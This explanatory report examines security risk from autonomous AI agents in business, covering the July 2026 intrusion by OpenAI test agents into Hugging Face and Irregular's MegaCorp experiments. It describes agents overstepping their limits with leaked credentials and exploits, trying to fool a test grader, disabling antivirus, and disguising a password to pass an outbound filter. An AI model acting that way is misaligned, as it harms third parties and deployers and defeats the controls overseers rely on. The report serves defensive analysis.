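# Security risk to organisations that deploy autonomous agents in business processes

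## Agents in business processes and the access they are given

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools, such as a command shell, a web browser or a company application. An agent opens files, changes records and sends messages itself, whereas a chatbot leaves a person to act on its answers. Kinza Yasar reports in TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* that companies now connect agents to customer databases, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software. The deployer is the organisation that puts an agent to work and grants it access. It is usually a different company from the developer, which trained the model. Neither company specifies in advance each step the agent will take.

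An attacker can misuse an agent's access through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent will read. Even without an attacker, an agent that cannot finish an ordinary assignment by permitted means may break into a system to finish it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), agents that OpenAI was testing did this in July 2026 to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in a hack that lasted several days.

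### The loop, the harness and the account

Hannah Moran of the AI developer Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model receives instructions and a list of the tools it may call. It replies with a request to use one of them, for example to read a particular file. Software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model uses the result to choose its next step, and the loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or the software reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

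Developers call the software around an agent's language model the harness. It supplies the instructions, tools, memory of earlier steps and limits. A language model alone produces only text, so an agent can act on a company's systems only through the tools someone has put in the harness. Tools differ widely in how much they allow. One that fetches an invoice by its number can do little else, whereas a shell can run almost any command the machine will accept.

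In an invented example, a manufacturer has a finance agent that compiles a monthly report on what the company paid its suppliers, which invoices are overdue and which contracts are about to expire. On the first working day of each month, the harness starts the agent with a standing instruction. The agent lists and opens the invoice files, finds that the totals do not match the ledger, and discovers that one supplier appears under two names, although nobody told it to look for duplicates. It merges the entries, looks up the contract dates and writes the report into a shared folder.

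The finance agent does all this through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The account comes with a credential, a password, key or token that proves to a system which account is making a request and what it may do. When the agent requests a file, the file server checks the credential but not whether the supplier report needs that file. The logs record which account opened what, and when, but often not what prompted the agent to do it.

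An account often gives an agent more access than anyone intended. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that, in office work done through a browser, a user may authorise an agent to work in one application while single sign-on (one login that opens many applications), stored sessions and saved browser passwords expose others. The harness then has to turn a loose request into definite limits. In the paper's example, the instruction "Update the project" does not by itself authorise an agent to edit a colleague's record or read an unrelated message.

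Organisations also widen agents' access for convenience. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to reduce friction. The organisation reviews those permissions only once, at launch. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which might well rule out this purchasing agent, since supplier contracts are confidential.

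The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that an account gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber applies the rule to agents, saying each should have its own account, with permissions that the company grants for the task rather than permanently. The rule is harder to apply to an agent than to a program whose needs someone can list. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asks the public how anyone can set least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". The institute has since published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more,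 according to the project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

### Why an agent differs from a script

Companies have automated work of this kind with ordinary code for well over a decade. A script, a fixed list of instructions written by a programmer, could compile most of the supplier report using the same service account and credential. It would open the same files in the same order every month. If a file were missing, it would either stop with an error message or skip to the next, as the programmer had chosen. It would not detect the supplier with two names unless someone had foreseen the problem.

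A script does only what its code tells it to do, even if its account allows much more, so its excess permissions mostly go unused unless somebody steals the credential or makes a programming mistake. An agent chooses each step from everything its tools and account allow, so on any run it could use permissions that nobody expected it to use. Security staff who read an agent's instructions before approving it therefore can't be sure which files it will open next month, as they could with a script.

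Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, makes a similar distinction within AI systems. In a workflow, language models follow code paths that a programmer fixed beforehand, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest design that does the job, and keep agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Deployers can therefore choose between the two, though the word "automation" tends to obscure this. The supplier report might run well as a workflow, with a model to read the messy invoices and ordinary code to select which files to open.

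Companies choose agents anyway because agents can cope when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, lists the ability to recover from errors and persist toward a goal among the things that make these systems powerful. If a colleague renames an invoice file, a persistent agent finds it under the new name and delivers the report on time. This persistence becomes a problem when the obstacle is deliberate, such as an access restriction. Persistence also depends on the model. IT Brief UK reported OpenAI's observation that its earlier models tended to stop when they ran into limits, while a newer one kept trying.

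Human employees also improvise, including with company passwords, but employers rely on more than access controls to keep them in check. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents have no professional responsibility, no career or reputation to protect, and no penalties of the kind people face. The paper argues that an organisation cannot assume an agent will use its own judgement to hold back, as a trusted insider would. Developers train models to respect limits, which gives agents some restraint, but a deployer cannot easily inspect that training and has no manager to call if it fails.

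### When a file returns "access denied"

Suppose that the invented manufacturer's legal department moves the file of supplier rebates into a restricted folder. The next month the finance agent requests the file and the server returns "access denied". Without the rebates the agent cannot work out what the company really paid, but its instructions call for a complete report by noon. Its task is now infeasible, meaning that the agent cannot complete it by the means its deployer permits. The agent cannot tell from the server's message whether legal decided that finance should not see the file or someone forgot to update a list.

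The agent has three honest options:

- It can report the block and stop.
- It can ask the owner of the file for access and wait for an answer.
- It can deliver a partial report that states plainly which figures are missing and why.

All three are ordinary features of agent design. Schluntz and Zhang describe agents that pause for human feedback when they meet a blocker, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that, by default, an agent should stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. The partial report is honest only if readers can see that something is missing. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says a model should make any shortfall in its help clear and never imply that weaker work is its best. An agent that left out the rebates without saying so would fail that standard, though it would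 not have broken into any system.

An agent that is denied access to a file could dishonestly get in another way, by using someone else's password, changing its own permissions, or exploiting a flaw in the file server. Any of these is an intrusion, which means gaining access to a system or data without authorisation, whatever the purpose. The agent's purpose here is harmless, because it is only trying to finish a report its employer asked for, but it has still opened a file it was not authorised to open. If it used a colleague's password, the server's log now shows the colleague's name. If that password also opens the payroll system, the agent could get into that too. Security staff call this lateral movement, which means using access to one system to get into others.

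It is harder to say whether an agent has done wrong when its account technically allows more than the deployer has said it may do. For example, if an old copy of the rebate file is in a folder that the service account can read, the agent can open it without bypassing any controls.

Agents have also met this kind of obstacle outside fictional companies. OpenAI describes a training run in May 2026 in which an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to documents on Google Drive, which it could not fetch because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. After reasoning at length about a way round, the agent tried to reach the internet by compromising an internal service that supplied it with software packages. The attempt failed. This happened in a training environment, not a finance department, and one episode cannot establish how often agents behave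 this way. It does show that a task can be impossible by accident, because it depends on documents the agent cannot reach.

Besides least privilege, deployers have several defences against agents choosing a dishonest option. One is a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from reaching other systems. OpenAI's research sandboxes were meant to give each agent a usable computer while separate controls governed its connection to the network. Sandboxes suit testing better than business use, because business agents need access to valuable data. A finance agent, for example, is useless unless the deployer lets it reach the company's invoices.

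A monitor is a system that watches an agent's actions or its reasoning and raises an alert. Dane Sherrets of the security company HackerOne suggests to TechTarget that a monitor could alert a person whenever an agent calls a tool or contacts a web domain that is not on an approved list. The agent can take many more steps before somebody reads the alert. With automated response, software blocks the action, pauses the agent, revokes its credentials or isolates the machine without asking anyone first. The national agencies recommend automatically reducing an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. At the invented manufacturer, such a rule might stop the agent the first time it tried to log in as somebody else. It might also stop the supplier report every time the agent did something unusual but harmless, such as searching for a supplier under a second name.

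### Three views of the risk

People who study these cases hold three main views. Some see a company's own agent as a threat inside its network, to be guarded against like any other intruder. *Emergent Cyber Behavior*, from the security company Irregular, is a leading statement of this view. It describes experiments in which agents given routine office tasks in a simulated firm broke through access controls although nobody had asked them to. Others attribute the known intrusions to test conditions and missing safeguards. OpenAI calls the July case an "outlier scenario" and stresses that the models ran without the protections it gives to customers. A third group holds that permissions determine how much harm an agent can do, whatever its inclinations, so deployers should focus on permissions. The three groups disagree about whether an infeasible task causes an intrusion or only reveals an existing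 tendency, how often agents break in during ordinary use, whether automated response can stop an intrusion early enough to matter, and who is responsible for the damage when it does not.

These views are compatible, and some organisations combine them. A security manager could believe that agents will sometimes break in, that good safeguards make this rare, and that narrow permissions are worth having either way. OpenAI puts much weight on the missing safeguards, but it also tells companies that least privilege remains as vital as ever and that they should expect attacks by groups of agents. Irregular attributes the behaviour it found partly to instructions that urge agents to push past errors, and deployers can rewrite those instructions.

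## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Three accounts make this the best-documented intrusion by AI agents so far. Hugging Face published the first, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On 26 August OpenAI released a technical report on what its agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the research firm Redwood Research published an independent investigation the same day. The accounts agree on most of what happened in July, but only OpenAI's report covers events from May, when some of its agents could not get files that their tasks required.

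### Notes on a package server, May and June

In a training run, a developer sets agents a very large number of tasks and rewards success. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes had no internet connection, so agents installed software from a package server inside the research network. The server was Artifactory, a commercial product from JFrog, which could fetch packages from the internet for them. Many agents logged in to it with the same credential.

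The agent that could not reach its spreadsheet's documents on 8 May attacked this server and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent on a different task lacked a protein database file and wrote a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May other agents had found such notes and begun adding their own. The shared credential let agents write files as well as download them, so they could leave notes without breaking into anything. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but some were now using the server as a message board.

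Also on 13 May, another OpenAI agent needed the same protein file. OpenAI had given this one limited internet access. When public searches turned up nothing, it tried Hugging Face, using a credential that a user of the site had left exposed online. This happened two months before the intrusion.

On 26 May agents reached the internet through the package server. Helped by information on the message board, they used server-side request forgery, in which a user makes a server send requests that the user could not send directly. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this at the time, but the activity continued. A month later, agents taking a cybersecurity test exploited another flaw in the server and made themselves its administrators. Their traffic overloaded the server on 4 July.

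OpenAI took the server offline the next day, stopped using the shared credential for new work, blocked the flaw and told JFrog about it. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board. The flaws also affected other copies of Artifactory. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, pointed to release notes for the product that list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

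### The test, and the way out of it

Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a particular software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a piece of data, called a flag, from the program it is attacking. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. Many had tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before.

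Agents regained internet access through the rebuilt server on 8 July. That evening, an agent concluded that it could not do its task in the intended way and left a request for help on the server in a form other agents could read. Wijk and colleagues traced the main message board to this request. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

On 9 July agents broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was using to run a related cybersecurity test. The application did not require a login. The agents could now run commands from outside OpenAI's network, though Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. Around the same time they found a leaked credential for an account at another service, which OpenAI does not name, and began storing files there.

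The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. The credentials belonged to ordinary users and gave both read and upload access. By then agents in several test runs had inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test they were taking.

### What the agents wanted

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the aim as obtaining test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In the summary of its technical timeline, which Bruce Schneier reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face also concludes that the agents were trying to steal the solutions instead of solving the challenge.

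According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents on the board had worked out within about four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could already produce the answers. But they had also read the published paper about the test, and took it to mean that a grader would check whether each flag came from the intended vulnerability. Most of them then wanted information about the grader so that they could fool it. The investigators had AI models label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Getting at the grader was the main motive for about 60, and finding solutions or other agents' records of the test for about 30, though many had both motives. These proportions are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the labels closely.

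On either reading, the agents broke into a company to cheat on a test. OpenAI's version of the test never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The attack did not improve any scores.

### The intrusion, 11 to 13 July

Hugging Face's servers automatically open the datasets that users upload, so that visitors can preview them. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a weakness in this process, and the server returned internal files, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. The agent could read files but could not yet run anything. Another agent repeated the exploit and posted the method on the board, and hundreds of agents dropped other projects to work on Hugging Face.

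Shortly after 16:00 UTC an agent used a second weakness, a template injection flaw, to run its own command on one of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process uploaded data. Agents compromised more workers that evening, collected credentials from them and used these to move to other systems. Just before midnight one agent had full control of an underlying machine. Early on Sunday other agents showed that they could create new programs with high privileges in more clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one system.

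The agents then took private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account that held material for the related test. They obtained credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, its private network and its staff messaging platform. On Monday they copied source code and used a stolen key to propose a change to a private code repository, but the change never reached any software that Hugging Face released. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents that day. A large share of the agents on the board, including the ones coordinating the attack, had stopped at the same moment early on Sunday, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

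| Measure | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker actions recovered from logs | about 17,600 | Hugging Face, in Schneier |
| Agents that used the message board | about 1,200 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Messages and files they posted | over 70,000 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Agents that joined the attack | about 700 | Wijk and colleagues |
| Production workers on which agents ran code | 41 | OpenAI |
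| Private code repositories copied | 4 | OpenAI |
| Time from code on one worker to administrator access across clusters | under 13 hours | OpenAI |

Hugging Face's count starts on 9 July, two days before the agents got anything out of its servers, and includes what they did from their base at Modal. The 700 agents were a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. Most agents never used the board, but of 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent took part.

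They did so even though they often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and did not take part. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds but kept using stolen credentials.

### What the agents damaged and what they left alone

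In its July disclosure, Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with the public models, datasets and applications on its site, and said it had checked that its published software packages were clean. It was still working out whether customer data had been exposed. According to the later timeline, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the cybersecurity tests, and the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or on how its products work.

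Hugging Face still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials across its systems, hire forensic specialists and advise its users to change their access tokens. It also reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI also counted four accounts at four other services that agents had entered with leaked credentials. The agents used one as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read from the other two.

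Agents also attacked OpenAI, turning back to its research network between 13 and 19 July. On 19 July, in a separate test run, agents running on a different unreleased model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left on the package server, and used them to regain administrator access to it. From there, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. OpenAI's responders began shutting the tests down that evening.

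Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected any of this with Hugging Face. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was safe. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI discovered the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

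### How far the record can be trusted

The basic sequence of events in the intrusion is well supported, because two companies with different interests have evidence for it. Hugging Face, the victim, reconstructed the intrusion from logs it recovered from the agents' outside base, and described it before knowing who was responsible. OpenAI later found the same credentials and storage account in its own records. It is less certain what the case implies about agents elsewhere, for reasons to do with both the models and the investigation.

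OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it ran the test without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea that the AI acted on its own, since "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". He has a point about responsibility for the test conditions, although nobody instructed the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI has found in preliminary experiments that its production safeguards sharply reduce this behaviour in the same test.

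One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. It accounted for roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers but which ran here with reduced safeguards. The Sol agents did less, but one ran code on a Hugging Face worker by repeating the prototype's method, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one. The attack was therefore not the work of the prototype alone, though the prototype's conduct should not be taken as typical of products on sale.

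Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI formally limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, but almost everything they saw dated from 7 July or later, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gave the period as 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the training episodes of May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's handling of it. The outside investigators therefore cannot confirm the first part of the chronology, which relies on OpenAI's account.

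Within their window, the investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and concluded that agents in their set had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant traffic. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore fairly reliable. The findings about motives are less reliable. Nobody could read transcripts of that length in six days, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors and adopting the attackers' point of view, and could not rule out that some had misled them.

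They took no payment, though OpenAI supplied computing credits that they value at about $400,000. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of their drafting, but they stand by their findings.

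A fuller inquiry would need access to training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to search that data for earlier incidents of the same kind. It also suggests experiments that remove parts of the data to see how the behaviour changes. Until such work is done, explanations of why these models behaved as they did depend largely on OpenAI's own analysis.

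### Why a laboratory's case matters to other companies

Any company can be the victim of such an attack. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, and the agents attacked it because they inferred that it might hold something useful. They exploited two common weaknesses, passwords and keys that users had leaked and a service that automatically processes files from strangers. A firm that accepts invoices or job applications through a website has a similar service. The agents also used a Modal customer's application as a base for the attack, and all that customer had done to interest them was run a similar test on an unprotected page.

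When Hugging Face staff gave the attack logs to commercial models for analysis, the providers' safety filters rejected the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need one.

Security specialists disagree about how much of this is new. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* repeats familiar advice to isolate whatever executes code, keep credentials short-lived and narrow, and monitor machine accounts. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls will not be enough as agents become more capable. The July intrusion partly supports both views. The software's makers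 did not know about several of the flaws, so installing patches promptly would not have closed them. But the agents also relied at nearly every stage on credentials that had been left exposed or given too much access, which companies can address now. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including ones that anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

It is less obvious that an ordinary company could end up in OpenAI's position, as the operator. Few businesses run tens of thousands of agents at once, let alone assign them hacking tasks with the filters off. But some of the arrangements that failed are familiar in business, such as one credential shared by many agents and an internal server that everybody trusts. A deployer with a smaller security team than OpenAI's might well learn of its agents' conduct from the victim. The hacking test also came late in these events.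 The agents that first left notes on the package server in May, and first tried a stranger's credential at Hugging Face, were looking for a data file that their task required but OpenAI had not made available.

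## The view that a company's own agent is a threat inside its network

Corporate security is mostly designed for attackers who must first get in, by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system. A company's own agent is already inside, with an account, tools and a job from the deployer, and its requests resemble ordinary work. People who regard the agent itself as a threat conclude that security staff should plan for it much as they plan for an employee who might do damage from within.

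Irregular, which tests models for AI developers, distinguishes this threat from the better-known danger of an outsider hijacking an agent through prompt injection. It uses the term "agentic threat actor" for an agent that, without being hijacked, decides that attacking the company is the way to get its task done.

### An insider without a grudge

An agent can be compared to an insider even if it lacks the motives of a spy or a resentful employee. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memorandum on AI in the US government, draw on official American definitions under which an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, "wittingly or unwittingly". An official who leaves secret papers on a train would meet this definition. The memorandum argues that, by the same definition, the risk from an agent is "functionally indistinguishable" from the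 risk from a member of staff. However, most of the rules on insiders refer to a person, so they may not cover an agent with the same access.

Most human insider cases are undramatic too. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, attributes most of them to a mix of access, convenience and weak oversight. *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations* (2026) predicts that agents will fail as employees do, by doing whatever is easiest. A clerk at the invented manufacturer might borrow a colleague's password for the same reason as the finance agent, to finish the report by noon.

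Agents can also do damage without breaking into anything. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, gave agents 110 harmless requests in simulated workplaces and ran each one five times. Even the best of four model configurations broke a safety boundary on 27.3 per cent of the tasks. In one task, the boundary was not to reveal an employee's resignation in a shared calendar invitation while scheduling meetings about the departure.

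On this view, an agent is more worrying than a careless employee because it can draw on far more knowledge of how to break into systems and can keep trying without tiring. Most employees stop when they see an "access denied" message, but a security researcher gets curious. Models are trained on a great deal of writing about security, and according to Irregular they often respond as the researcher would.

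*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence of this persistence. The study took programming repairs that agents could normally complete and blocked them, for instance by making files read-only so that only an administrator could restore access. It covered 19,371 attempts by eight model configurations. Where an agent needed outside help, it nearly always saw enough evidence of this within a few steps, yet about a third of these runs used all 80 permitted steps. In 3.89 per cent of blocked runs, agents requested something plainly off limits, such as guessing an administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling the tests that their work had to pass. Blocked agents usually fail by wasting time, but a company whose agents hit thousands of such blocks a month would regularly see them request off-limits actions.

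### Three jobs at MegaCorp

Irregular had already looked for this behaviour in office work, in experiments it released in March 2026. It set up a fictional company, MegaCorp, on a real network with working servers and applications, and gave agents three routine jobs: researching questions in the company's internal wiki, looking after a backup server, and drafting social media posts. Irregular published the agents' standing instructions in full, and none mentions hacking or security.

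The agents ran on publicly available models from leading developers. Irregular does not name the models, say how many times it ran each job, or give a rate for any outcome. Its online summary refers to "a meaningful fraction of runs", but according to the full report the agents usually refused in two of the three jobs.

In the wiki job, a user asked for the date the chief executive would step down and the successor's name, and said that only the coming shareholders' report contained them. A lead agent passed the request to a second agent, the analyst, which had an ordinary login to the wiki and could run any code. When the wiki denied it access to the report, the analyst told the lead agent that only administrators could read the document, which is what a deployer would want.

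The lead agent's instructions, however, included "Do not take no for an answer!" and told it to have its subordinates work creatively around obstacles. It sent the analyst back with the false claim that the board was furious, and then ordered it to exploit any vulnerability it could find. The analyst read the wiki software's source code, found a flaw and used it to impersonate an administrator, and the user received the restricted information.

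A single agent did the backup job, saving files to a Windows server when staff asked for them over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions described the downloads as highly urgent and added, "Don't accept errors for any reason". The file in the test was malware, and Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, blocked it. The agent was likely to stop at that point, but in the run that Irregular describes, it tried to switch Defender off and lacked the permission. It then looked through the scripts on the server and found an administrator's password in one unrelated to downloads. It used the password to disable Defender and saved the malware.

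In the LinkedIn task, an author agent and a reviewer agent turned technical documents into posts. The source document contained an administrator's username and password. A user asked for a post with all the access details, falsely claimed that management had approved this, and warned that the company would lose money if anything was missing. The reviewer agent usually refused to publish the password, but the author agent sometimes persuaded it to approve the post by arguing that the decision belonged to management.

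MegaCorp also had a filter that scanned outgoing posts for secrets, and it blocked the draft. In most runs the reviewer then gave up. In others the two agents kept disguising the password until a version got through. The agents had legitimate access to the document, so this was a leak rather than an intrusion, but anyone who recovered the password from the post could have used it to break in.

### The four factors

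Irregular names four factors that contributed to this behaviour. It warns that the list is incomplete and that a case need not involve all of them.

One is access to general-purpose tools. All three jobs included an agent that could run code or commands it chose itself, and Irregular thinks this makes an attack more likely. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tried to isolate the effect of tools by asking two open models, with and without tools, to transfer money in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. One of the models, Llama 3.1, never advised breaking the limit when it could only reply in text. With a tool that could move money, it broke the limit or tried to in as many as 85 per cent of cases, depending on how the request was worded. Part of this result is true by design, since a model without tools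 cannot make a forbidden transfer. Both models are also much older and weaker than the ones companies now use.

Irregular also blames instructions that urge persistence. Deployers write them because they help agents finish more tasks, but an agent may take "handle issues creatively" as permission to attack. The backup agent cited the urgency and importance of the downloads in its reasoning just before it tried to disable Defender, which supports this explanation. But an agent's stated reason may not be the real cause, and the bank experiment gave mixed results. Compared with plain requests, requests that described an emergency made Llama 3.1 break the limit less often and the other model break it more often.

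Irregular doubts that adding a phrase such as "but not malicious" to an instruction would solve the problem, although it reports no test of this. In the programming tests, Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool for handing a problem to a person and told them that not finishing was acceptable. The share of blocked runs with off-limits requests fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent, but the change made almost no difference for one model, which rarely used the tool.

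The third factor is an obstacle that invites investigation. The page on which MegaCorp's wiki refused access also explained how to report a security vulnerability and pointed to the software's public code repository, and the analyst went there. Irregular compares this to "nerd sniping", a joke term for distracting an expert with an irresistible problem. Its report includes no run with a plain refusal page, so the effect of the extra text is unknown.

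The last factor is a loop between agents. When neither of two agents can finish, each may push the other to try something else, and the pressure builds without any person adding to it. The lead agent in the wiki job never encountered the refusal itself and had only the analyst's account of the problem and an instruction to reject excuses. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes more broadly, from cases that include the July intrusion, that the safety of single agents often fails to carry over to groups.

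Groups of agents can also break a company's rules when no member of the group breaks its own. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of company workflows, describes customer service agents that each grant a customer credit within their own limit but together exceed the company's cap. It also lists reviewers that defer to authority as a risk, which is roughly how MegaCorp's reviewer came to approve the password. But the threat does not require agents to interact, since the backup agent worked alone.

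All three jobs involved broad tools, insistent instructions and an obstacle. Irregular does not report removing any of these to see whether the behaviour stopped, so each is a plausible cause, but Irregular has not separated their effects.

### The attacker, the planted passwords and the firm

Irregular's online summary opens by stating that nobody asked the agents to hack and that no adversarial prompting was involved, which is true of the wiki job but not of the posts job. In the posts job, a malicious user asked the agents to publish a password and lied about having approval. The agents devised their own way past the filter, but they were carrying out a harmful order rather than solving a routine problem.

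The backup job also began with an attacker. In the full report, the attacker has got into the company's Slack and sends the link to the malware, but the online summary leaves the attacker out. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Irregular, had already described a version of this test, including the attacker, in *Securing the AI Frontier*, a Sequoia Capital interview from late 2025. He called it a toy environment and did not expect many such things to happen in the wild yet. The attacker's part was small, however. The message only asked the agent to download a file, and an employee who had received the link in good faith could have sent the same message. The agent tried to disable Defender without being asked to.

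Irregular also planted the weaknesses that made the attacks work: a secret key in the wiki's source code, an administrator's password in a script, and credentials in a document meant for public posts. Yet it writes that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards and that the agents operated under least privilege. This is hard to accept, because an agent that can read the administrator's password has, in practice, the administrator's access, and Irregular itself calls leaving secrets in files a common bad practice.

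The planted weaknesses do more to explain why the attacks succeeded than why the agents attacked. The backup agent tried to switch Defender off before it found the password, and the lead agent was demanding exploits before the analyst had found a flaw to exploit. Both attempts might well have failed at a company with better-secured servers, but its security staff would still have had an agent trying to disable their defences.

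Defenders of the experiments can also reply that real companies leave passwords in files and write urgent instructions all the time. The evidence on passwords is fairly good and extends beyond the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that strayed out of a test and entered three real organisations through weak passwords and other basic openings. Looking only at successful break-ins makes such openings seem more common than they are, since one of those models scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. But an agent inside a company can also search through scripts and documents that nobody has checked for years.

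The evidence on urgent instructions is thinner. Irregular calls them standard practice among people who design agents, but it cites no survey of what companies write. MegaCorp's instructions are also among the more forceful. A manager who told staff never to take no for an answer and to work around any obstacle would share the blame if one of them broke into a colleague's files.

Irregular stands to gain if companies accept its conclusion. *Partnering with Irregular*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, reported that the firm was already earning millions and was building security tools that other businesses would need. Lahav said in his interview that Irregular planned to work first with the AI laboratories, because they meet new problems earliest, and to have solutions ready when ordinary deployers need them. This gives Irregular a reason to publish its most alarming runs, and without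 a count of the runs, readers cannot tell how selective it was. Its transcripts may still be accurate, and other researchers could build something close to MegaCorp from the instructions it published.

Irregular also built the environments in which the Claude incidents happened. A misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, and Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one of its own models exploiting a real website after the same mistake. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular admits that it mistakenly gave a fictional target the name of a real domain. Irregular's errors are a reason for someone else to repeat its other experiments, although an open internet connection would not explain what the agents did inside MegaCorp. The incidents add little to the insider argument, because the models had been given a target to attack.

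### Where the comparison with an insider fails

After those incidents, Irregular qualified the comparison, writing that models pose "a very different type of risk" from human insiders, with different patterns of harmless activity. Security staff often catch insiders by noticing a departure from their normal behaviour, such as copying files at night. Lahav expects this method to run into trouble with agents, since nobody has a clear picture of what is normal for them.

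Agents also differ from disloyal staff in their goals. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reviewed dozens of breaches and found that the agents had improvised ways to meet objectives set by people. MegaCorp's agents fit that description, since each was trying to do what somebody had asked.

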